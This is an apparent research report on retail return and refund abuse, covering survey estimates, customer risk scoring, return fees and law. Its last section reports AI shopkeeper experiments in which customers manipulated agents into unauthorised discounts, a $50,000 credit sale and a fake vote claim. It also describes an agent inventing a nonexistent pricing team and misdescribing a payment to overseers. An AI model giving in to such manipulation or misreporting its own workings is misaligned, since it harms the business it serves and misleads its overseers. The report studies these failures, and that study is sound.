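The Federation surveyed only people who had returned an online purchase in the past 12 months, so its 20% doesn't apply to all shoppers. If half of all shoppers had returned one, and nobody else could have sent back a decoy, the rate among all shoppers would be 10%. Credit Connect's *One in 40 shoppers admit to falsely claiming a refund* reports that only 2.5% admitted to a related offence in a British survey by Cifas during the pandemic. The two surveys differed in country, year and question, so the eightfold gap doesn't show that American shoppers are more dishonest.

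A later Cifas survey, *A fifth admit to retail refund fraud or knowing someone who has*, combines people's own behaviour with that of their acquaintances, so its figure can be much higher than the share of people who commit refund fraud. If only 2% of people had committed it, offenders were spread evenly, and each respondent answered for themselves and ten people they knew, about 20% of respondents could truthfully say yes. The survey also found that 35% of people aged 16 to 24 would be willing to lie to get a refund, but many of them may never do so.

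The Federation's best-known finding, that 45% of shoppers consider it acceptable to bend the rules on returns, has a similar weakness. The question was whether it is "ever acceptable to bend the truth". Someone who would exaggerate a fault only after a shop had treated them badly could answer yes. In its summary, the Federation changes "the truth" to "the rules" and adds that people feel this way particularly when they are unhappy with a purchase. Its table of admissions labels the same 45% as people who admit to bending the truth "sometimes", although the question was whether doing so is acceptable, not whether they had done it.

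### Chargebacks, missing parcels and discounts

The best regular source on abuse that involves no ordinary return is the yearly survey by the Merchant Risk Council, a non-profit association for online merchants. Two Visa businesses that sell payment and dispute tools co-sponsor it, but an independent research firm collects the answers. The 2026 edition covers 1,278 people in 37 countries who manage payments and fraud for merchants.

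Visa reports that 41% of these merchants had experienced refund or policy abuse in the past year, more than any other kind of fraud. In 2024 the figure was 48%, according to Digital Transactions. Part of the fall may be because the organizers added more merchants in Europe, where refund abuse is less common. Yet 61% of merchants said refund abuse had increased, and only 10% said it had decreased. Perhaps fewer merchants are affected but each faces more of it, or perhaps people who manage fraud tend to feel that it is getting worse.

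A merchant that looks harder for abuse also finds more, so a careful shop can look worse in the survey than a careless one. The Council's members reported an average of 5.2 kinds of fraud, while other large merchants reported 3.8. The organizers think members face more attacks and are also better at detecting them.

In the survey, 52% of merchants reported customers falsely claiming that goods never arrived, making this the most common form of refund abuse. If only merchants who had already reported refund abuse answered this question, the share of all merchants would be nearer 21%. Neither figure measures what share of missing-parcel claims are false.

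Appriss puts fraud and abuse in "claims and appeasements" at $21 billion in 2024, though it is a vendor and the figure mixes several abuses. The category covers reports of missing, damaged or defective goods, and the credits that shops give in response. The total is about 1.4% of the report's figure for American online sales. If it is also part of the $103 billion, as the report's labels suggest, then Appriss counted some claims where nothing was returned when it calculated abuse as a share of the value of returned goods. Without the $21 billion, its rate for 2024 would be about 12%.

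**False chargebacks.** Merchants believe that 17% of the disputes they class as fraudulent are first-party misuse, down from 20% a year earlier. In North America the figure is 21%. The average dispute of this kind costs $82 to resolve, which can be much more than the price of the item. The percentages reflect merchants' beliefs about customers' intentions. Verifi's definition of first-party misuse also includes honest mistakes, so the share that involves lying must be smaller.

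In the survey, fraudulent orders also averaged 3.5% of accepted orders. If 17% of those were first-party misuse, that would be about six in every 1,000 accepted orders. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because not every fraudulent order leads to a dispute. The survey also averages merchants' answers, so a small shop may count as much as one with a million orders.

A quarter of merchants reported abuse of coupons or discounts, down from 32% the year before, though the sample changed between the two years. This figure also counts merchants, so it doesn't show how many discounts went to people who weren't entitled to them. PayPal counted the suspect accounts themselves and found 4.5 million, but they came from a single promotion that attracted bots.

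### How concentrated abuse is

The same amount of abuse can come from a few persistent customers or many occasional ones. If five people make 20 false claims each, a shop can end the problem by closing their accounts, but no customer's history looks unusual if 100 people make one false claim each.

The evidence about returns in general is better than the evidence about dishonest ones. Post & Parcel's *Retail Economics* reports British research in which 22% of the people who return things account for 45.5% of returns. They average about three times as many returns each as other returners. But many people in this group are honest. It includes slow returners, who buy on impulse and later regret it, as well as serial returners, who plan to send things back.

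Rogers, who has surveyed retailers about returns since the 1990s, says in a Knowledge at Wharton article that the customers whom shops might restrict are "generally a small segment". This is an opinion, and Rogers also thought that shoppers had become more willing to take advantage of retailers between 1998 and 2018.

In the National Retail Federation's *Rethinking return fraud in retail* (2026), the head of Happy Returns says that nearly one in five fraudulent orders in the company's 2026 data came from organized networks. The true share could be higher, because a network that uses a different account for every order would look like unrelated customers.

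No published figure shows what share of abusive customers causes half of the losses. Retailers could calculate it for the cases they catch, but repeat offenders are easier to catch, so abuse would look more concentrated than it is.

### Best estimates for each kind of abuse

| Pattern | Best estimate | Method | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return fraud, excluding wardrobing | 2% to 9% of American returns | Appriss Retail's transaction data and the National Retail Federation's survey of retail staff | Low |
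| Wardrobing | About 4% of online returns | Calculation from shoppers' admissions, assuming one worn item each per year | Very low |
| Decoys, empty boxes, missing items and altered labels | 3% to 12% of online returns | Calculation from shoppers' admissions, assuming one act of each kind per year | Very low |
| Returns of stolen goods | Share unknown; 48% of retailers report them | Appriss Retail's survey of 150 executives | High that they are widespread, none on the amount |
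| False claims of missing, damaged or defective goods | About 1.4% of the value of American online sales | Calculation from Appriss Retail's loss estimate | Low |
| False chargebacks | Up to 17% of disputes that merchants class as fraudulent | Merchants' beliefs, reported by Visa | Low to moderate |
| Promotion abuse | Share of discounts unknown; 25% of online merchants report it | Merchants' reports, published by Visa | Moderate that it is common, none on the amount |
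| Dishonest complaints about quality | 5% to 18% of complaints | Recalculation from Joosten and Horváth's expert-reviewed Dutch cases | Moderate for those cases, low for ordinary shops |

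## How retailers screen customers and limit losses

A shop can learn very little from one report of a missing parcel, but a customer's eighth report in a year is harder to believe. Many retailers therefore check the customer's history as well as the goods or the carrier's record. This helps against most kinds of policy abuse, because people who get away with it once often try again. Shops that do this will also suspect some honest customers.

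### How customer scoring works

Customer scoring turns a customer's past dealings with a shop into an estimate of how risky the current request is. It usually has five steps:

1. **Collect records.** The shop stores each customer's purchases, returns, claims and payment details. Some stores also record a driver's licence at the returns desk to help them spot patterns of abuse, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Returns, Driver’s Licenses and The Retail Equation*.
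2. **Link accounts.** Software looks for accounts that probably belong to one person or household.
3. **Calculate a score.** A statistical model compares the combined history with earlier cases and estimates the chance that the request is abusive.
4. **Apply thresholds.** The shop decides in advance which scores lead to which response.
5. **Act.** The shop refunds at once, waits for an inspection, refuses the request or bans the customer.

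Appriss Retail's *Claims and Appeasements Authorization* lists passports, device identifiers, gift cards and digital payments among the details the company's software links. In its example, a customer orders 20 pairs of athletic shoes under different names and contact details, then reports them missing one at a time. The orders share a delivery address, so the software connects the claims and blocks replacements.

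Retailers also have to link records across shops and websites. Appriss Retail blames unconnected records for $4 billion in fraud on goods that customers bought online and returned in a store.

Linking accounts through shared details can group separate customers together. If Ana shares an address with Ben, and Ben once used Carla's card, a poorly designed system could treat all three as one customer and count Carla's returns against Ana. A shop can reduce these errors by requiring two matching details before linking accounts, or by giving a shared address less weight than a shared device.

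The thresholds should depend on what each mistake costs. Let *p* be the chance that a return is abusive, *L* the shop's loss if it refunds an abusive return, and *c* the cost of an inspection. If inspections always find the abuse, inspecting before paying is worthwhile when:

*p* > *c* / *L*

Refusing without an inspection is riskier because an honest customer may never come back. If *B* is the future profit that the shop loses by wrongly refusing someone, refusing is better than paying only when:

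*p* > *B* / (*L* + *B*)

Suppose an inspection costs $10, an abusive return of a coat costs the shop $200, and a wrongly refused customer would have brought in $600. The shop should inspect any returned coat with a risk of abuse above 5%, but refuse the return only if the risk is above 75%. These figures are invented, but the two thresholds will usually be far apart.

Retail TouchPoints' *What the 2025 Holiday Return Season Revealed about Retail’s Fraud Problem* (2026), by the chief executive of the fraud-software company NoFraud, describes a graded approach in which customers with a good history get instant approval and riskier requests go to a short manual review. Repeat abusers may get less time to return items, or only store credit.

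### Why many flags are wrong

Suppose a screen catches 80% of abusive returns and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. Its results depend heavily on how common abuse is. The table uses two of the published estimates, 9% and 2.2%:

| Out of 10,000 returns | 9% abusive | 2.2% abusive |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive returns | 900 | 220 |
| Abusive returns flagged | 720 | 176 |
| Honest returns flagged | 455 | 489 |
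| Total flagged | 1,175 | 665 |
| Share of flags that are right | 61% | 26% |

The screen is equally good in both columns, but at the lower rate almost three out of four people it flags have done nothing wrong. Software for spotting fake damage photographs has the same problem.

If *b* is the share of returns that are abusive, *s* the share of those that the screen catches and *f* the share of honest returns that it flags, the share of flags that are right is:

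*sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

With this screen, most flags are wrong whenever fewer than about 5.9% of returns are abusive.

The shop should still inspect a flagged $200 coat before refunding it, because a 26% risk is well above the 5% at which inspection makes sense. But even a 61% risk is below the 75% needed to refuse the refund. A flag from this screen alone therefore justifies only a delay of a few days, after which an honest customer should get the full refund.

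If the shop instead refuses all flagged returns, its accounts may not show the harm to honest customers. Suppose each return is worth $100 and 2.2% are abusive. The shop keeps $66,500, of which $48,900 should have gone to honest customers. A manager who counts every refused refund as prevented fraud would think the screen prevented nearly four times as much fraud as it did.

The chief executive of NoFraud, a vendor, says that automated checks at several retailers decline roughly 5% of claims because of fraud or abuse, but doesn't say how anyone confirmed that those claims were dishonest. In the National Retail Federation's survey, 85% of merchants said they used AI or machine learning against return fraud. 45% called it effective, and 40% said the results were mixed.

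The errors also add up over time. If they were random, a customer who made seven honest returns in a year would have a 30% chance of being falsely flagged at least once. But they are unlikely to be random, because a score based on a customer's history will tend to flag the same people repeatedly, such as someone who is hard to fit and returns a lot of clothes.

### The Retail Equation and its critics

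The best-documented scoring system belongs to The Retail Equation, a subsidiary of Appriss. Retailers send the company details of purchases and returns, and its software gives the cashier a recommendation when a customer asks for a refund. Depending on the retailer's policy, the customer may get a warning or be unable to return anything for a while.

The Retail Equation (2022) says that this happens to about 1% of consumers. That is far fewer than the screen in the table would flag, so the company's threshold may be strict. But the figure is a percentage of consumers rather than returns, and it doesn't show how many of those consumers were honest. Even when a system flags very few people, most of them could be honest.

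The company says its models use a customer's history with only one retailer, which may include that retailer's other store brands. In a second notice, The Retail Equation (2022) says it doesn't share personal information with credit agencies, employers, insurers or landlords. A refusal at one chain should therefore not count against the customer at a competitor.

The company advises customers who want to avoid another refusal to return items less often, return less expensive items and meet the deadline. Only the deadline is normally a shop rule, so a customer who follows all the rules but returns expensive shoes that don't fit could still look like an abuser.

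A customer whose return is refused can ask The Retail Equation for a report of the transactions behind the decision and can challenge errors in it. Only the retailer can reverse the refusal or pay a refund, so the customer may have to deal with both companies.

Shoppers sued The Retail Equation and several large retailers in July 2020. In an amended complaint the next month, *Hayden et al v. The Retail Equation, Inc. et al* (2020), they alleged that the retailers used risk scores to "deny valid returns and exchanges". In July 2021, a judge dismissed the claims against The Retail Equation because the complaint was "too vague" about the data involved, according to Law360's *Shadi Hayden v. The Retail Equation, Inc. et al*. The shoppers then filed a more detailed version.

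The new complaint named Sephora, CVS, Home Depot, Gap and others. It alleged that the scores drew on identity documents, social media, the records of suspected relatives and information about other customers in the store at the time. The company's own description is very different.

The court ruled on that complaint in May 2022. In the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Shadi Hayden v. The Retail Equation, Inc. et al* (2022), the judge permanently dismissed most of it:

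| Claim | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The score broke federal rules on consumer reports | Dismissed | The score did not decide whether anyone got credit |
| Retailers broke California's privacy statute | Dismissed | They chose to share the data, while the statute covers failures of security |
| Unfair competition and unjust enrichment | Dismissed | The privacy claim already offered an adequate remedy |
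| Invasion of privacy | Allowed to continue | Customers might not expect shops to use data about their relatives this way |

At that stage, a judge assumes the alleged facts are true, so the ruling doesn't establish that the company used information about anyone's relatives or social media. Law360 lists no later decision in the case. A second proposed class action, *Hannum et al v. The Retail Equation, Inc. et al*, makes similar claims against Best Buy, Dick's Sporting Goods and other retailers.

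The privacy ruling suggests that linking accounts is legally riskier than scoring customers. The judge noted that courts often treat sharing basic customer data as routine business, but considered the alleged use of relatives' data more serious. A retailer that links accounts only when they share a card or device takes less legal risk than one that guesses from surnames.

### Rules that apply to everyone

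A shop can also tighten its rules for all customers. This avoids judging individuals but restricts honest customers too. In Appriss Retail's 2024 survey, 67% of retailers required proof of purchase and 59% limited returns to 30 days or less. Only 35% used software that approves, warns or refuses customers in real time.

**Return fees.** In the National Retail Federation's survey, 72% of merchants had begun charging for at least one way of returning goods in the previous 12 months. Most had other reasons besides fraud, such as the cost of shipping and handling. They reported these effects:

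| Reported effect of return fees | Merchants |
|---|---|
| Fewer returns | 53% |
| More complaints | 47% |
| More return fraud | 44% |
| Less return fraud | 42% |
| Lost customers | 37% |
| Lower sales | 24% |

The answers on fraud are split almost evenly. If a shop takes back faulty goods for free, return fees might increase some abuse by giving customers a reason to claim that an unwanted item is faulty. Merchants with a growing fraud problem may also be more likely to introduce fees, which would make the fees look harmful even if they helped.

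A retailer can target heavy returners with a fee, without scoring customers. According to InternetRetailing, the fashion retailer ASOS began charging British customers £3.95 if they kept less than £40 of an order. The fee falls mainly on people who send nearly everything back, but also on someone who ordered one dress that didn't fit. PrettyLittleThing faced criticism for its £1.99 fee because customers blamed its inconsistent sizing for many of their returns.

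**Store credit.** A $100 refund in store credit costs the shop only $50 if the customer spends it on a $100 jacket that the shop bought for $50. Credit is also less useful than cash to someone returning stolen goods. An honest customer who needed the money is worse off and may dispute the payment with their bank.

**Limits on repeat claims.** A shop might refund two missing parcels a year on request and demand more evidence for the third. The limit should depend on how often the customer orders. If 1% of parcels go missing at random, about 1 in 70 honest customers who order 50 times a year will lose at least three, compared with about 1 in 9,000 of those who order ten times. Some honest customers will lose more than these figures predict because thieves return to the same porch. Once a customer reaches the limit, requiring a one-time delivery code for future orders is fairer than refusing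 the claim.

**Bans.** Closing an account stops further claims from it, but only account linking can stop the customer from opening another. InternetRetailing reports that ASOS faced anger on social media in June 2025 when it closed the accounts of serial returners. Some frequent returners are following the rules, so retailers should give a warning and set a clear limit before banning anyone.

### Whether stricter rules reduce fraud

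In the Appriss survey, 84% of executives said their companies had changed return policies in the past year to fight fraud. But Appriss's chief executive said retailers were finding that stricter policies were "not reducing the returns fraud they face", according to Food Logistics' *Fraudulent Returns and Claims Cost Retailers Billions in 2024*.

Appriss had a commercial reason to reach this conclusion. It sells customer scoring as an alternative to stricter rules, and it commissioned the survey of 150 executives and 1,000 consumers from a content marketing business, according to Retail Dive. The survey also had no comparison group. Fraud might have risen further if the retailers had not changed their policies.

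The result is plausible, though, because someone who lies about a parcel can do so as easily under a 14-day rule as under a 60-day one. Appriss also says staff often bypass policies to appease customers, and a rule that staff don't apply won't deter anyone.

The evidence that strict rules lose customers is somewhat stronger, although it also comes from surveys. Appriss found that 55% of consumers had decided against buying from a retailer because of restrictive return rules. In the Federation's survey, 57% of shoppers said they had stopped shopping with a retailer that started charging for returns, up from 40% a year earlier. Only 24% of merchants reported lower sales after introducing fees. Shoppers may overstate how often they leave, and some merchants may not notice when they do.

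A retailer could settle much of this by trying a fee or deadline in some regions but not others, then comparing confirmed abuse and profit between the two groups.

### Legal limits in the EU and UK

European law protects many returns, even from customers with suspicious scores. The EU's Consumer Rights Directive generally gives online buyers 14 days after delivery to cancel without giving a reason, and another 14 days to send the goods back. The United Kingdom has kept the same periods in its Consumer Contracts Regulations 2013. Exceptions include made-to-order goods and hygiene products whose seal the customer has broken. Purchases in a physical shop have no such protection unless the goods are faulty.

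These rules restrict most of the controls above:

| Control | What the law allows for an online purchase within the withdrawal period |
|---|---|
| Shorter return deadline | None below the legal minimum |
| Return fee | The customer can have to pay return postage if the shop said so in advance, but not a restocking fee |
| Store credit | Only if the customer agrees, since the refund normally goes to the original payment method |
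| Refund after inspection | The shop can wait for the goods, but not indefinitely once the customer proves that they sent them |
| Refusal because of a score | No, if the withdrawal is valid |

The non-refundable charge that Hess, Chu and Gerstner proposed for catalogue shopping would therefore be unlawful for most online purchases in Europe. A shop can still act against wardrobing by deducting money from the refund, but only if it finds signs that the customer used the item more than they needed to examine it. Someone who sends back a cheaper camera than the one they bought has not returned the goods, so the shop doesn't owe them a refund.

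Since June 2026, EU law has also required online shops to provide a clearly labelled function for withdrawing from a purchase. Customers can use it without having to persuade a clerk or an AI support agent.

Separate rules cover faulty goods. In the UK, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 gives customers 30 days to reject them for a full refund. After that, they can ask for a repair or replacement. In the EU, sellers are generally responsible for at least two years for faults that existed at delivery, and the usual first remedy is repair or replacement. The seller also bears the risk of loss until the customer receives the goods, so a limit on missing-parcel claims can't remove a customer's rights when a third parcel really is lost.

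EU data protection law restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects. Automatically refusing a refund that the law guarantees would probably qualify, but a customer who only loses access to instant refunds would have a weak case. The UK loosened its version of this rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, but people there can still contest such decisions and ask for a human review.

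A shop may generally refuse to sell to a customer in future, as long as it does not discriminate unlawfully. It still has to honour that customer's rights over earlier purchases.

### Legal limits in the United States

American retailers have more freedom, because federal law gives no general right to return an unwanted item bought in a shop or online. State laws often require shops to disclose their return rules, and a customer with faulty goods may have rights under a warranty.

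The main dispute over scoring is whether a risk score is a "consumer report" under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. If it is, the company that produces it must disclose its data and investigate errors, and a shop that refuses someone because of the score must tell them. The judge in the Hayden case decided that the score was not a consumer report, because the retailers already had the customers' money and were not lending them any. The judge found that it made no difference that one retailer's contract called The Retail Equation a "consumer reporting agency".

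The reasoning is open to challenge because the order discusses only credit, while the Act also covers other purposes. These include some business transactions that the consumer starts, and a return looks like one of them. A district court's ruling doesn't bind the rest of the country, so another court could disagree.

*The Retail Equation*, a page from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, tells consumers that they can get a free report from the company and describes their legal right to dispute errors. But the CFPB's *List of Consumer Reporting Companies* (2025) cautions that a listing doesn't mean the Fair Credit Reporting Act applies to a company. Customers can still use the company's own process for getting reports and disputing errors, but they may be unable to enforce it in court.

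The regulator seems unlikely to clear this up soon. It has dropped six enforcement actions under the Act, and a legal analysis on Mondaq predicted no new rules in 2026. A hiring lawsuit may produce a clearer answer about automated scores in general. ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026) describes job applicants' claim that an AI-generated "Match Score" is a consumer report. The applicants have an easier argument than the shoppers because the Act names employment.

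### Why these controls sit outside the conversation

Retailers put many controls in the till, the order database and the payment system because a customer can't change the recorded purchase price by arguing with a clerk. The payment system can reject a refund that exceeds that price, a second refund for the same item or a payment to a different card, even if the clerk believes the customer. Customers can still argue about things the clerk has to judge, such as whether a coat looks worn.

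Appriss Retail's *Engage Return Authorization* describes software that controls receipts, refund amounts and payment types in this way. The software needs the original sales record and the product code of each returned item. In the company's example of the missing shoes, the customer speaks to an employee, but the software declines the replacements. The decision depends on earlier claims and a shared address, so the customer could not change it by persuading the employee.

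This protection disappears if staff can override the system freely. Appriss says that store workers bypass policies during the holidays to keep queues moving, and that retailers often override their online rules to cope with the rush. Each override lets the customer's manner influence the decision again. Similarly, if an AI support agent can switch off the payment system's refund checks, a customer only has to persuade the agent to get the money. When the payment system checks every refund, a customer who persuades the agent may be promised a refund but not receive it.

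Records can contain false information. When a clerk accepts a customer's false claim that a parcel never arrived and enters "lost in transit", the next employee sees what looks like a fact. Shops can reduce this problem by storing the customer's claim separately from the carrier's evidence, so that five unverified claims don't look like five confirmed losses.

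## AI shopkeepers and the customers who exploited them

An AI shopkeeper can set a price, lower it and refund the purchase in the same conversation, often without any of the outside controls that retailers place on their clerks. The best-documented example is Project Vend, an experiment that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude language models, began with Andon Labs in 2025. The customers were mostly Anthropic employees, and many tried to take advantage of the shop.

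### The office shop

The shop was a small refrigerator in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with baskets stacked on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Claude Sonnet 3.7, which staff nicknamed Claudius, ran it for a month. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test*, the instructions told Claudius that it owned a vending machine, should make a profit, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

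Anthropic gave Claudius tools to search the web, keep notes, send emails and change checkout prices. Customers reached it through Slack, a workplace messaging service. Andon Labs employees restocked the shelves. They also acted as the wholesaler, without telling Claudius.

Customers soon found they could get lower prices by asking. Claudius gave out many discount codes after staff coaxed it on Slack, and let many other customers use them to reduce prices it had already quoted. It also gave some items away, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube, a heavy novelty item. These were goodwill concessions, and Claudius had almost unlimited authority to grant them.

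Claudius also offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up about 99% of its customers, as one of them pointed out. If a shop pays *c* for an item and gives nearly everyone a discount of *d*, its list price has to be more than *c* / (1 − *d*) to make a profit. At 25%, that means charging at least a third more than the item cost. A drink that cost $2.40 and had a list price of $3 would sell for $2.25, a loss of 15 cents. (The drink is an invented example.)

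One employee asked Claudius for a tungsten cube as a joke, and others followed. Claudius quoted prices without finding out what the cubes would cost. The shop's value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a large number of cubes to sell for less than it had paid. Customers who accept a bad price haven't necessarily abused a policy, and some of the losses came from poor shopkeeping. Claudius also didn't accept an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online.

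When the employee questioned the staff discount, Claudius agreed and announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. Claudius could still issue codes, so the new rule depended on it refusing every customer who asked for one. Anthropic says learning and memory were substantial problems in this phase.

Anthropic also suspects that training as a helpful assistant made the model too willing to grant requests. But Claudius refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances. A model can refuse requests like these and still grant discounts too readily, perhaps because a discount looks like an ordinary favour.

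Andon Labs had already tested several models in a simulated vending business. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,218, compared with $844 for a human who ran the same simulation. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told PYMNTS that the biggest difference in the real shop was that human customers could talk to the agent.

### A supervisor with the same weakness

The second phase used newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claudius also received software for tracking customers and orders, a better web browser and an inventory system that showed what it had paid for each item. It could send payment links so that customers paid before it ordered their goods. Anthropic added no new defences against manipulation.

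New instructions required Claudius to research the price and delivery time before answering a product request. Anthropic considers this one of the most effective changes. Money-losing weeks became rare, and the business added a second machine in San Francisco and expanded to offices in New York and London.

Anthropic also gave Claudius a chief executive, a second AI agent called Seymour Cash. It set sales targets, barred margins below 50% and required its own approval for every financial decision. After it started, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled.

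The table applies these changes to an invented month of trading:

| Remedy | Reported change | Cost before | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounts, at $2 each | Down about 80% | $200 | $40 |
| Free items, at $5 each | Down by half | $100 | $50 |
| Refunds, at $10 each | Tripled | $100 | $300 |
| Store credits, at $10 each | Doubled | $100 | $200 |
| Total | | $500 | $590 |

In this example, a manager who tracked only discounts would see a large improvement while the shop gave away more than before. A discount usually costs the shop part of the price, but a full refund costs it all of it. The real total given away could have risen or fallen, depending on how many of each remedy the shop gave at the start and how much they were worth.

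The supervisor's pricing rule may have encouraged the switch. If Claudius sells a $20 item at a 50% margin and then refunds the customer, the sale still complies with the rule, even though the customer gets a better deal than a discount would have given. A limit on what the agent gives away therefore has to cover every remedy it can grant.

Some of the extra refunds may have been justified, since the shop was selling more and customers were owed money if special orders never arrived. Anthropic reports how the number of refunds changed, but not the number per sale. Still, it concludes that the shop may have started making money in spite of the supervisor.

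The supervisor refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many, or roughly 89% of the total. Claudius readily granted requests on its own, so it seems unlikely to have passed on only deserving cases, which would have made that rate reasonable.

Anthropic says the two agents shared many blind spots because they used the same underlying model. Suppose each agent alone would wrongly approve 30% of undeserving requests. If their mistakes were unrelated, only 9% would get past both, but if they made the same mistakes, 30% still would, and the supervisor would add cost without stopping any of them. Two copies of one model are likely to be closer to the second case, since a story that persuades one will probably persuade the other.

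Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) includes an exchange about a customer's suggestion to stock gym membership cards. The agent running the shop predicted more than $500 a month in income with no risk, and the supervising agent enthusiastically repeated both claims without questioning them.

The fall in discounts may also have had other causes. Anthropic says that better instructions helped curb the discounts and that its employees had begun to tire of asking for deals, so the figures can't show how much of the fall was due to the supervisor.

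### A disputed vote and a contract for onions

While staff were voting on a name for the new supervisor, one employee told Claudius that their entire part of the organisation had voted for a particular suggestion. Claudius accepted the claim without evidence. It then confused naming the supervisor with choosing a chief executive, and announced that the employee who had suggested the name had been elected to the job. The experimenters had to intervene to give the position to Seymour Cash.

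This was a joke among colleagues, but the chief executive's job included approving refunds and credits. If the result had stood, one customer would have used a false claim about a vote to gain a say over what every customer received. Controls on refunds and credits are of little use if the agent also accepts a customer's word about who is in charge.

In another case, a product engineer asked for a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Neither agent objected. The supervisor proposed 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound, or $260. The engineer would buy the onions elsewhere, and the two sides would settle the difference between the agreed price and the January price.

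The shop would have owed the engineer $60 if onions were at 80 cents a pound, and $540 at $2 a pound. The most the shop could have gained was $260, if onions became worthless, but its possible loss had no limit. The contract was also illegal in the United States under the Onion Futures Act of 1958. The supervisor cancelled the plan after another employee mentioned the law.

The engineer broke no shop rule, so this was not policy abuse. The problem was that the agents could agree to a kind of business that nobody had considered when setting up a snack shop and that no refund limit or return policy would have covered.

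### The newsroom trial

By late 2025, Anthropic's employees were trying to trick Claudius less often, so the company gave *Wall Street Journal* reporters control of a Claudius shop in their newsroom, where they could test the first and second set-ups.

In December the newspaper published its own account, *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (Stern, 2025), in which the agent gave away a PlayStation and ordered a live fish. According to Wilkins, in *Anthropic’s Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt*, the agent at one point advertised everything in the machine as free, and the trial ended after three weeks.

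Reports of the loss differ. The *Journal*'s headline puts it at hundreds of dollars, while Toohey (2025), in *AI vending machine lost $1,000 to social engineering*, says the agent finished more than $1,000 in the red. Social engineering means manipulating someone, usually by deception, into doing something they shouldn't.

Persuading an AI shopkeeper is more damaging than persuading a clerk because the AI can change prices. A clerk who gives in to one customer usually loses one goodwill payment, but when an AI shopkeeper sets its prices to zero, even people who never spoke to it can take items for free.

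The PlayStation case also shows that a shop could lose more than its stock is worth. An agent that can order goods on request may buy something expensive and then give it away.

### $50,000 of credit for $1,000

By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related businesses. More than 500 people had used them, and the agents running them had used six language models. Total sales were just over $14,000. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, although Andon Labs staff regularly intervened.

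Andon Labs says the agents often put pleasing customers ahead of profit. They gave discounts even when explicitly instructed not to. This is one of the report's most worrying findings for a shop that writes its refund limits only in the system prompt.

In the most expensive example, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 had launched a "happy hour" in which everything cost $1, including special orders. When a customer asked to buy credit for later, the agent offered $50 of credit for $1. Another customer asked for 1,000 of these credits. The agent first offered $1,000 of credit for $1,000, but after the customer objected, it agreed to sell $50,000 of credit for the same price.

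The agent then let the customer pay the $1,000 bill with the new credit. After another $13 of orders, the customer still had $48,987 in credit and had paid nothing for it. A ban on buying credit with credit would have stopped the payment.

The $49,000 that Andon Labs describes as a direct loss is the face value of the credit. If the customer had spent it on goods that cost the shop half their selling price, the shop would have lost about $24,500, which is still more than all seven machines had ever taken in sales.

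During the happy hour, the agent also agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. After someone questioned whether the shop could afford the promotion, the agent sent Andon Labs an urgent message estimating that the orders would cost about $493,000 to supply and bring in $40. In the message, the agent still described the credit sale as a $1,000 cash investment, although the customer had paid with credit.

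The agent eventually cancelled orders from the happy hour. Andon Labs doesn't say whether those included the $50,000 of credit. Colleagues playing with an office machine may accept a cancellation, but a customer who had paid real money might not.

A scoring system that a customer introduced may have been part of the cause. The agent had agreed to rate customers' "trust" and "business" in every message, and Andon Labs thought it was focusing far more on these ratings than on profit. Andon Labs found that reminding an agent of its profit target helped it refocus, but a shop can't rely on customers to provide these reminders.

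In another incident, people copied the Slack profile of an Andon Labs employee and persuaded the agent to agree to sell MacBooks for $5 each. No computers were handed over, because a human had to approve every purchase. A better model might have noticed the absurd price, but it could not have reliably told the impostors from the employee, because the agent could see only a user's name.

The agents also gave false accounts of how they worked. When asked who made sure prices were fair, an agent running on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b described a pricing team that didn't exist, then invented four names for its members. A shop that wants to know why an agent granted a refund should therefore check the order records and tool calls before relying on the agent's explanation.

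### Shops open to the public

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* that the office machines led to larger businesses within a year. Andon Market, the San Francisco shop run by Luna, is relevant here because it is open to the public. According to Stan, Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and manages the shop through security cameras, email, a phone line and a company card.

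Luna had lost a large part of its $100,000 budget by September 2026. Schäfer, in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*, citing *Der Spiegel*, gives these figures for roughly the first four months:

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Starting budget | $100,000 |
| Money left | Just under $62,000 |
| Revenue from 800 products | About $25,000 |
| Cost of running the AI | About $26,000 |

The shop took in about $31 for each product it sold, and the AI cost slightly more than that. The reported problems were weak sales, high running costs and odd prices, with no sign of customers draining the shop's money. Some of Luna's prices were too high, such as $48 for a book with a printed price of $25.

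At least one customer tried to negotiate the price of a $75 hoodie and find out how Luna set its prices, he told Axios in *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*. Luna refused to reveal its margins, and he didn't get the discount.

A single failed attempt doesn't show that Luna is hard to manipulate. The setting may also have helped Luna resist. Luna had planned to have no price tags and make customers phone it for every price, but the employees overruled it and labelled the goods. Customers who can see a price have less reason to discuss what they should pay. They also have to make their case with an employee nearby, which may deter people who would readily do so on Slack.

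The café in Stockholm has had similar financial trouble. It opened in April 2026 under an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. In its first weeks it took in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, according to *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026). Some of the money went on setup, but Mona also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and canned tomatoes that weren't used in any dish on the menu.

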